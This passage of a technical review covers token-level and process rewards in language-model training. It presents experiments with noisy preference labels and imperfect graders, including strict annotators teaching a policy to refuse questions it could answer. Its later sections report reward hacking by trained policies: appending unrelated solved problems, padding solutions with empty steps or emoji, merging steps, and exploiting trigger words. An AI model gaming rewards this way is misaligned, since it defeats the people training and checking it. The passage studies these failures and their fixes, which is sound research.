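In December 2024, Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for rewards on single tokens and called for dedicated evaluation datasets. Their three examples came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. Besides rewarding the answer in capitals, DPO rewarded a wrong answer where the right one was "one dog", and failed to reward a correct answer of 4. T-REG gave rewards of the correct sign in all three cases.

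Researchers can instead measure held-out preference accuracy, which needs no token labels. They set aside some preference pairs during training and count how often the sum of token rewards is higher for the preferred response:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{t} r^{w}_{i,t} > \sum_{t} r^{l}_{i,t}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This measure tests whether a model's ranking carries over to new pairs. But like the DPO loss, it depends only on each response's total, so it can't measure whether the right tokens get the credit.

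An UltraFeedback prompt asks the model to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and then give the first number. Suppose one response answers 99 and another answers 1, each with an explanation. The invented rewards below show two ways to rank them.

| Part of the response | Sensible credit | Wrong credit |
|---|---|---|
| "99" in the preferred response | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Explanation in the preferred response | 0.2 | 1.5 |
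| **Total for the preferred response** | **1.2** | **1.2** |
| "1" in the rejected response | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Explanation in the rejected response | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| **Total for the rejected response** | **−0.9** | **−0.9** |

Both sets of rewards score the right response 2.1 points higher, so both would count as correct in a test of preference accuracy. But the set with the wrong credit would give PPO a negative reward for the correct number and a positive one for the mistake. The rewards for the explanations outweigh these errors and make the ranking right, perhaps because the model has learned to recognise a confident style.

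Pairs that differ in only a few words make a stricter test. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents BMC, a refinement of DPO that trains on such pairs. It objects that automated methods usually generate the preferred and rejected responses separately, ignoring how the two relate. According to Jiang's *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), BMC has a language model change the undesired parts of the rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide. Training then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ.

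If two responses differ only in their last token, a correct ranking shows that the better token has a higher reward than its substitute. If they differ earlier, the ranking can also depend on the rewards of all later tokens, which can change even where the words are the same because the text before them is different. Jiang also uses the prompt about the five numbers to compare the token rewards from DPO and BMC on a held-out pair. Pictures like this can reveal an obvious mistake, but one pair can't show how common such mistakes are.

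Edits could also provide token labels for a benchmark, but they would need checking first. The 81.4% accuracy of TLCR's discriminator is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens GPT-4 left unchanged. If edits change 20% of tokens and the score includes the rest, a discriminator that labels every token neutral would score 80%. Edits also reveal little about the size of a reward. According to *Bridging and Modeling Correlations*, a method called DRLC uses fixed values, as FIGA does. Labels from edits can be used to test the sign and location of a reward, but not whether one mistake deserves twice the penalty of another.

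Human labels do not depend on an AI editor, but Wu and colleagues found that people rarely agree on exactly where an error begins and ends. A test that required a match on every token would penalise rewards for disagreements that also occur between people. A fairer test might be whether the lowest reward in a response falls within the sentence that people marked as false, although this would not measure how accurately credit is assigned within the sentence.

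Researchers could also insert errors deliberately, as Rafailov and colleagues did in the summary of a job offer. They would then know where each error is, and repeating this on thousands of responses would give an error rate. That rate might be too optimistic, since a salary that contradicts the source text is easier to notice than many of the mistakes language models make on their own. The substitution experiment described in Zhang's survey remains the most direct reference, although the resources it requires limit it to small samples.

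## Training experiments with controlled reward errors

To measure how much an annotator's mistakes harm training, researchers deliberately put errors into labels or rewards, train the same model on each version and compare the results. The annotator's accuracy alone doesn't measure this harm. Some of these experiments use preference pairs, usually with DPO. Others use correctness rewards, where a grader accepts or rejects each answer the policy writes and an algorithm such as GRPO trains the policy on the verdicts. The grader may be an answer key, a program or an AI annotator.

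### Flipped preference labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early systematic test at Google. Nobody knows the true preferences in a real dataset, so the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and defined its choices as correct. T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers paired these responses, labelled the pairs with the reward model and corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained T5-Large on the pairs with DPO and counted how often the reward model preferred T5-Large's new responses to those it wrote before DPO.

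The results were similar for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. Up to a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the win rate was still above 50%, so training helped a little. With half the labels wrong, which means they carry no information, the win rate fell below 50%.

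Random label flips may explain why the damage accelerates. The number of labels needed to tell which of two responses of similar quality is better grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. Compared with noise-free labels, about 6 times as many are needed at 30% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise. One flipped labels at random, another made more mistakes on close pairs, and the third added an independent random error to each response's score. All three did about the same harm at the same noise rate. None of them favoured a feature such as length, so the result doesn't extend to systematic bias. A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage and sometimes made it worse.

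Newer experiments compare their results with those of DPO trained on the original labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels and found that DPO's quality fell steadily as the share rose. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B at flip rates from 5% to 30%. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset. Every training method got worse as the flip rate rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flipped labels.

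These papers all introduce alternatives to DPO, so their experiments may favour settings in which plain DPO does badly. The labels they start from also contain errors. If 20% of the original labels are already wrong, flipping 10% at random makes 26% of them wrong, an increase of only 6 points. The experiments therefore measure how much added noise harms performance when the labels are already imperfect, and the same amount of noise may have a different effect on perfect labels.

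Real annotators also make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, such as length. All the existing methods became much less accurate at predicting preferences as the overall flip rate rose. DPO and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy, lost accuracy fastest.

### What a policy learns from single verdicts

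Win rates measure how much performance a policy lost overall, but not what it learned from a particular wrong label. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced errors from training questions to new ones in 814 GRPO runs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer received 0, and "I don't know" always received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 test questions.

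Suppose the policy names Belgrade as the capital of Yugoslavia in seven of eight samples and abstains in one. If the grader accepts "Belgrade", GRPO gives each answer an advantage of about 0.4 and the abstention about −2.6. If the grader rejects it, the signs reverse, and the update makes the policy more likely to abstain on a question it answers correctly.

The graders included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five smaller AI annotators with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each smaller annotator saw only the question and the answer, estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and accepted the answer if that probability was high enough. With a threshold of 0.5, the annotator Qwen3.5-9B accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and Llama learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore also raised each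 annotator's threshold until it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then until it accepted about 50% or 35% of answers.

Strictness has an unavoidable cost. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is correct and a grader accepts only a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the correct ones, however much it knows. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were correct. At its strictest threshold Qwen3.5-9B accepted 37% of answers, so it had to reject about 56% of the correct ones, and that is also the share it did reject. Its judgement affected only which correct answers those were.

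Reward errors on individual answers mostly affected the policies' answers to training questions. The cleanest test used a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling function that left no pattern to learn. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policies' wrong answers to training questions, because the policies had memorised which mistakes earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance. In tests with real annotators, each annotator accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other annotators did. The gap was 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

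Correct verdicts also had little effect on performance on new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the same model before training: sample 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where they agree least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The graders' knowledge corrected about one answer per hundred new questions. A reward can only select among answers that the policy already gives, and the grader is not available when the policy answers a new question.

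Reward errors carried over to new questions whenever they followed a pattern that the policy could detect in the question or in the form of its own answer. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The effect on new questions was 67% as large as on training questions, compared with 1% for errors without a pattern. An annotator's preference for length would probably carry over in the same way.

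### Twelve answers about former states

Reward errors can also be concentrated in one type of question. The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At its strictest threshold, Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those 12 answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of 0.96, below the threshold of 0.98.

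To test the effect, the researchers wrote questions about the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama's usual answer was correct for 187 of the former states. After training with this annotator, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187 questions, but to only 1% of the present-day questions for which its usual answer had been correct.

The table shows the results as the threshold rose. The last column is for policies trained with the answer key plus random rejections, set so that these policies abstained about as often as the others.

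| Threshold for Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Former-state training answers rejected, of 12 | Known former-state capitals refused | Refused after random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 13% | 49% | 2 | 0% | 3% |
| 0.80 (as lenient as the answer key) | 26% | 18% | 6 | 42% | 5% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 8 | 88% | 33% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 11 | 98% | 54% |

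Random rejections led Llama to refuse 54% of these capitals at the strictest level, so strictness alone accounts for a large part of the loss there. Strictness explains little at the answer key's level, where Llama refused 5% after random rejections and 42% after non-random ones. The 42% average is uncertain, however, because the five runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

Changing the twelve verdicts by hand gives stronger evidence of causation. Yue and Vance copied the rejections that Qwen3.5-9B made at the answer key's level into a fixed grader, then altered only its verdicts on the twelve former-state answers. Over three runs per condition, Llama refused an average of 5% of the known former-state capitals in the test when the grader accepted all twelve answers (range 0–13%) and 90% when it rejected them all (range 79–100%). The twelve questions made up 1.6% of the training set.

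A similar experiment used rejections copied from another annotator, Mistral-Nemo-12B, at its strictest level. Llama refused 31% of the known former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. Qwen2.5-7B was less sensitive, refusing 15%, 41% and 76% respectively.

The policies also turned the annotators' partial tendency to reject former-state answers into a nearly blanket refusal to give them. Each annotator's Llama policy refused to give many correct former-state answers that the annotator would have accepted even at its strictest level, with the share ranging from 62% to 95% across annotators. Llama could still name the capitals, though. When the researchers prevented the policy trained with Qwen3.5-9B from writing "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

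A second case involved questions of the form "In what country is X?" After training with annotators at the strictest level, Llama refused 83% of the questions it had answered correctly and consistently before training, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. When the annotators were as lenient as the answer key, they did barely more harm than random rejections. The former capitals may therefore be an unusually clear example.

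### Why overall scores and a vote missed the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 would raise the abstention rate by about 1.5 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for normal variation between runs. In the experiment with the twelve verdicts, Llama abstained slightly less often when all twelve were rejections (6% of questions) than when all twelve were acceptances (8%). The average reward fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but that drop is too small to show that Llama had stopped answering most questions in a category.

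Across the three question sets, strict annotators mainly changed which questions the policies refused. Policies trained with them refused 25.5 questions per 100 new ones that they could have answered correctly, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections and abstaining at the same rate. A breakdown of refusals by question type would show which questions were affected if developers chose categories narrow enough to separate former states from present-day ones.

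A majority vote of five annotators didn't prevent the loss. With the vote set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten of Llama's twelve former-state answers, and Llama went on to refuse 95% of the known former-state capitals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote rejected eleven of twelve, and the policy refused 85%. Yet the vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single annotator did, according to a standard measure.

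Majority voting reduces errors when annotators tend to make different mistakes. If each of five annotators independently rejects a correct answer 30% of the time, the majority rejects it only 16% of the time. If each rejects it 70% of the time, the majority rejects it 84% of the time, so voting makes a common error more frequent. On PopQA, 76–88% of the correct answers that one strict annotator rejected were also rejected by at least two of three other annotators.

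A vote might still help if its better overall accuracy let developers relax the threshold. A looser version of the same vote rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, describes similar overlap elsewhere. In one of those studies, nine leading AI annotators made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

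Yue and Vance had more success with a grader that had no outside knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agreed, used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key, and Llama refused only 11% of the questions about known former-state capitals. The method still needs some labelled questions to set the required level of agreement, because an overconfident model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

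The real answer key also caused problems. On NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into Google, it rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they didn't match a short reference text. These false rejections occurred across all types of question, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions. In four of six runs, Qwen2.5-7B ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. Errors spread across question types can therefore do serious damage when the policy can safely abstain.

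### Random and model-aligned errors in reasoning tasks

In mathematics and programming, policies usually have no such alternative, and random errors seem to do less harm. Gupta and Joshi summarise the theory with two rates. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If errors are otherwise random, they scale the training signal by

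$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The policy improves when $J$ is positive, learns nothing when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, $J$ is 0.6.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues tested this by flipping the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on the MATH-500 problem set and reached 75.9% with clean rewards. It still reached 72.0% with 40% of the questions flipped, but failed to learn at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, which the formula doesn't predict. Plesner and colleagues instead flipped 10% of individual verdicts, which lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

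When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen many of the problems. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of them with a Qwen model, so tolerance of random errors may be less general than it looks.

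Model-aligned errors match the policy's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had written. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. A correction that works for random errors failed on these errors, even when it used the true error rate.

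This is probably because the policy can earn rewards for these errors. If the answer key wrongly lists an arbitrary number such as 7,431, the policy will almost never write it, so all the responses in the group score 0 and GRPO makes no update. If the key instead lists a mistake that the policy makes in three of eight attempts, those three responses get a positive advantage and the correct ones get a negative advantage. Both errors count equally in a noise rate measured on the answer key.

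Errors that a policy can trigger at will are even more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues built graders that wrongly accepted arithmetic responses with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The drop in accuracy depended on how often the policy used the feature before training and how much reward the feature added.

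### How accurate an annotator needs to be

*VerifyBench*, a study by Yan and colleagues, comes closest to giving a minimum accuracy above which an annotator is safe to train on. Gupta and Joshi report its finding that training with annotators of 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with annotators of 92% accuracy or more improved it. The finding leaves the wide range between 81% and 92% unresolved, and the thresholds would need testing before being applied to other tasks.

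Accuracy is a poor guide partly because it depends on how often the policy is right. If 80% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything and a grader that is wrong on a random 20% of responses are both 80% accurate. The policy can learn from the second, whose $J$ is 0.6, but not from the first, whose $J$ is zero.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained grader called xVerify that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker at judging fixed answers. As a reward, it improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than the checker did.

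### Ratings, critiques and tied rewards

The way developers question an annotator can change the trained policy, even when the annotator stays the same. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, such as mentioning a side effect, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria a response met. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the annotator. The even larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the results on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change in procedure.

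One experiment compared having the annotator mark each criterion as true or false with having it rate each criterion from 0 to 10. Training on the ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the annotator. But GPT-OSS-20B's judgements were less accurate when it gave ratings, in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy.

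Tied rewards probably explain the difference, since a somewhat less accurate reward can be more useful if it separates more responses. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six possible rewards, while ratings allow 51. If all eight responses to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Partial ties also matter. If six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the update treats the top six as equally good. Ratings reduced ties between responses in all eight settings and the share of completely tied groups in seven.

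Asking the annotator for its verdict before its critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, including ties for first place. The advantage was clearest with the 3-billion-parameter annotator. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.346 on one science test with the verdict first and 0.302 with the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak annotator may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

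Checking all the criteria in one request takes less compute than checking each separately, but it gave a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. It also produced more completely tied groups in all eight settings. The smaller annotator became more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list, so the reward partly depended on their order.

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On one medical test, ratings raised the score from 0.158 to 0.164, but the standard deviation across the true-or-false runs was 0.014. Accuracy was measured against a majority vote of three larger models, one of which also graded the final test, so the experiment can't show whether people would have agreed.

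### Token-level rewards from weak and strong models

None of the experiments above put errors into token-level rewards. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, varied the quality of a second model that supplied such rewards, but the rewards had no known error rate. Each token's reward was its log-probability under the second model, so more likely tokens received higher rewards. GRPO then compared the rewards at each position across the responses to a prompt.

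Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with rewards from eight different models, and two AI annotators compared its responses from before and after training. The best reward model gave a win rate of 70.0%, and all the trained reward models gave more than 59%. A network with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, gave 55.8%. The 5.8 points above 50% therefore came from something other than knowledge in the reward model, perhaps a change in length or style.

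Without this control, a developer could easily have taken a 56% win rate as evidence that the token rewards were right. The test doesn't show which tokens received the right credit, but win rates generally rose with the capability of the model that supplied the rewards.

### Carrying results between preferences and correctness

Results about random errors carry over best. For labels flipped equally in both directions, $J$ equals $1 - 2\varepsilon$, the same factor that weakens preference labels. Both Gao's DPO runs and Lv's mathematics runs stopped improving the policy at 50% noise. The size of the loss at lower noise rates doesn't carry over, because it depends on the model, the amount of data and how researchers measure success.

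A grader can make a false negative, which withholds the reward for a correct answer, or a false positive, which rewards a wrong one. Swapping a preference label combines both errors, because DPO then raises the probability of the worse response relative to the better one. Advice to prefer strict graders over lenient ones therefore doesn't apply directly to preference labels.

The experiment with former capitals depended on a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", and preference data contain no response with a guaranteed reward. But an annotator could consistently prefer cautious replies over correct ones on a single topic, and a policy trained on those pairs might learn to be evasive about the whole topic. Yue and Vance tried to test a similar effect on a task about refusing requests, but the annotators' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the question remains open.

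Policies find triggers such as "python" by generating new responses and receiving rewards for some of them. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of responses, which limits this search, although it can still learn a bias already in the labels. Training a reward model on preferences and then using PPO allows the search again. Random label noise may also become systematic at that stage. If flipped labels lead the reward model to score a phrase too highly, it will do so every time the phrase appears, and the policy can learn to repeat it.

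## Training runs in which models exploited process rewards

In the training runs described here, researchers rewarded policies with scores from process reward models, some of which had done well on benchmarks. The policies learned to write responses that scored highly without solving the problem, although nobody had deliberately introduced errors. Most documented cases come from mathematics, where researchers can detect the failure by checking answers against a key.

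### A second problem after the first

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained reward models that write out their judgements as text. To produce training labels, they had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The vote matched their own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. One version gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another marked each step before giving the verdict, and a third also explained each mark. Both step-marking models beat GPT-4o on ProcessBench.

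The researchers then used these models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions per problem. In the simplest design, the reward was the final verdict $y$, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. For example, one problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The reward model gave 1.0 to a response that worked out a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour, presented that as the answer, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2.

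The average training reward reached 1.0 within 50–100 policy updates with both step-marking models, while accuracy on MATH-500 and on two years of AIME problems fell to nearly zero. Training with the verdict-only model looked normal for about 400 updates and then collapsed in the same way. The reason for the delay is unclear.

The speed of the other two collapses is easier to explain. Appending a solved problem works on every prompt, so each time it earns a reward, the update makes the policy more likely to do it everywhere, whereas better algebra helps only on problems that need algebra. The exploit is also hard to unlearn. Once the reward model accepts all 16 responses to a problem, every advantage in the group is zero, and only the KL penalty, whose coefficient here was just 0.001, pulls the policy back.

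The researchers fixed the problem with a format rule:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot y$$

A response could earn a reward only if it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed answer and no text after the answer. With this rule, the policy trained on the explaining reward model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% for a policy trained with the answer key. Its lead over the answer-key policy is less certain than it looks, because on each of the two 30-problem AIME tests the lead was one problem.

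The rule stopped the policy from triggering the reward model's mistake but did not correct it. ProcessBench could hardly have revealed the mistake, because it tests whether a model can find errors in ordinary solutions, each to a single problem.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it for agreeing with the most common answer among its 16 solutions. Accuracy kept up with the answer-key run at first, but collapsed after 150 updates because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

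### Splitting steps and merging them

The other two exploits appeared when Rahman and colleagues used the marks on individual steps. One design combined the verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot \left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps and $k$ the number marked correct. A wrong solution with ten steps, eight of them marked correct, earns 0.32. Adding ten trivial but true steps raises the share marked correct to 18 out of 20 and the reward to 0.36.

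GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an extra 0.04 for padding can influence an update as much as correctness does. If all 16 solutions are wrong, with eight earning 0.32 and eight earning 0.36, their advantages are −1 and +1. A group with eight wrong and eight right answers would get the same advantages under a plain 0-or-1 reward.

The reward and the average number of steps rose together during training. After 80 updates, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270 updates, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, using separate steps to state that a number was in base $b$, write it out and simplify it. This reward design gave the lowest test accuracy of the four the team compared, even though the format rule was in force.

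A design called selective advantage also led to longer and longer solutions. It rewards tokens in steps marked correct when the solution is accepted, penalises tokens in steps marked incorrect when the solution is rejected, and gives every other token zero advantage. Rahman and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the reward model marking few steps as incorrect in long solutions. The formula suggests how this helps the policy. If a rejected solution has no steps marked incorrect, all its tokens get zero advantage, so a long wrong solution can go unpenalised.

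The opposite exploit came from a design called global step-reward, which the team took from earlier work. Each step receives $c/K$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. The step advantage at step $k$ is

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{c_j/K - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all solutions in the group. This counts for 20% of the final advantage, and the verdict on the whole solution supplies the rest. After some initial training, the policy began to put entire solutions inside a single pair of step markers.

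The researchers point out that a single correct step earns the full reward of 1, while the steps of a longer solution each earn a diluted reward. The problem is caused by subtracting the mean once per step, not by the dilution itself, since ten rewards of 0.1 also add up to 1. In a group of two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten, the mean reward over the 11 steps is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The single step gets an advantage of 3.2, whereas the ten-step solution gets −3.2 on its first step and stays negative to the end, so the update favours the solution that shows no separate steps.

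Rahman and colleagues dealt with both exploits by penalising step counts, though the paper gives no formula for the penalty. Selective advantage reached the highest accuracy on three tests, 44.0%, compared with 41.2% for global step-reward and 41.1% for the plain verdict, which gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Most of the benefit of these process reward models seems to have come from judging whole solutions better, and less of it from crediting individual steps.

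### Sums that pay for repetition

Padding works even better when step rewards are summed instead of averaged. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving a reward of 5 for a correct answer and adding each step's score from a process reward model, up to 1 per step. Six steps scoring 0.9 each were therefore worth more than a correct answer.

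The policy filled its solutions with very short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, without doing either. Later steps were single words or emoji that scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The reward model correctly gave the emoji low scores, but because these scores were still positive, each extra step increased the total, which reached 146.42.

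The model answered 24.9% of MATH test problems correctly before this training. Training with answer checks alone raised accuracy to 30.6%, while training with both answer checks and step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* describes, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and removes anything positive:

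$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, a step that scores 0.95 receives a reward of 0 and an emoji that scores 0.2 receives $-0.6$, so extra steps can no longer raise the total reward.

The difference rule, which the researchers call Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

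If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, so later steps can't add to its return, however many there are. The total from the second step, for example, is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7.

This rule resembles potential-based rewards, which are guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but it breaks one of the conditions for that guarantee because a step's reward depends on later text. In practice, PPO trains each step both to score highly itself and to lead to a correct final answer. A safe, empty statement can still score better than a useful but risky calculation, although it can gain at most 1.

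Both rules stopped the collapse. Clipping alone gave 30.3% on MATH, the difference rule 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for answer checks alone. Across six Qwen models, adding the step scores with both rules changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points relative to answer checks. Gains this small may be due to chance.

The researchers also tested for padding without training a policy. They took a correct solution and added junk such as "Step done.", repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence, then compared the reward before and after. Under the plain sum, the junk and the repeated middle steps raised the reward substantially. A fixed penalty per step also failed on both, while clipping and the difference rule passed. Averaging over steps failed too when the last sentence was repeated enough times. The test takes minutes, but it covers only exploits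 that somebody has thought of.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the same idea to training in a method called PURE. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. If $w$ is the position of the worst step, PURE instead gives step $t$ the return

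$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Later steps get nothing. To use existing software, the researchers approximate this by multiplying each reward by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

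As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. They used $T = 0.1$.

The invented scores below show why this helps. Wrong steps get negative scores, as they did from the team's own reward model.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong solution with one harmless step added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
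| Wrong solution with two harmless steps added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A harmless step such as "Let us read the question carefully" raises the sum by 0.9 and leaves the minimum unchanged. Two such steps give the wrong solution a higher sum than the correct one.

Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a solution from a real run. It had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps and ended in a wrong answer. With summed rewards, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculation steps had negative advantages, so the update taught the policy to plan and not to calculate. Policies trained this way eventually wrote long outlines ("combine constant terms", "apply known identities") without working anything out. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, every step had a negative advantage, and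 the first incorrect step had the most negative one.

In the training curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs that used the sum collapsed after 25 updates, even though the reward model had learned from the human step labels in PRM800K. By update 80, their average score on five tests was about 30%, below the 39.5% the model had scored before training. Runs that used the minimum remained stable for more than 200 updates. Without answer checks, the best saved version averaged 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training with answer checks alone. It also matched the accuracy of answer-check training on MATH-500 in around 30% of the updates.

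### What the minimum still gets wrong

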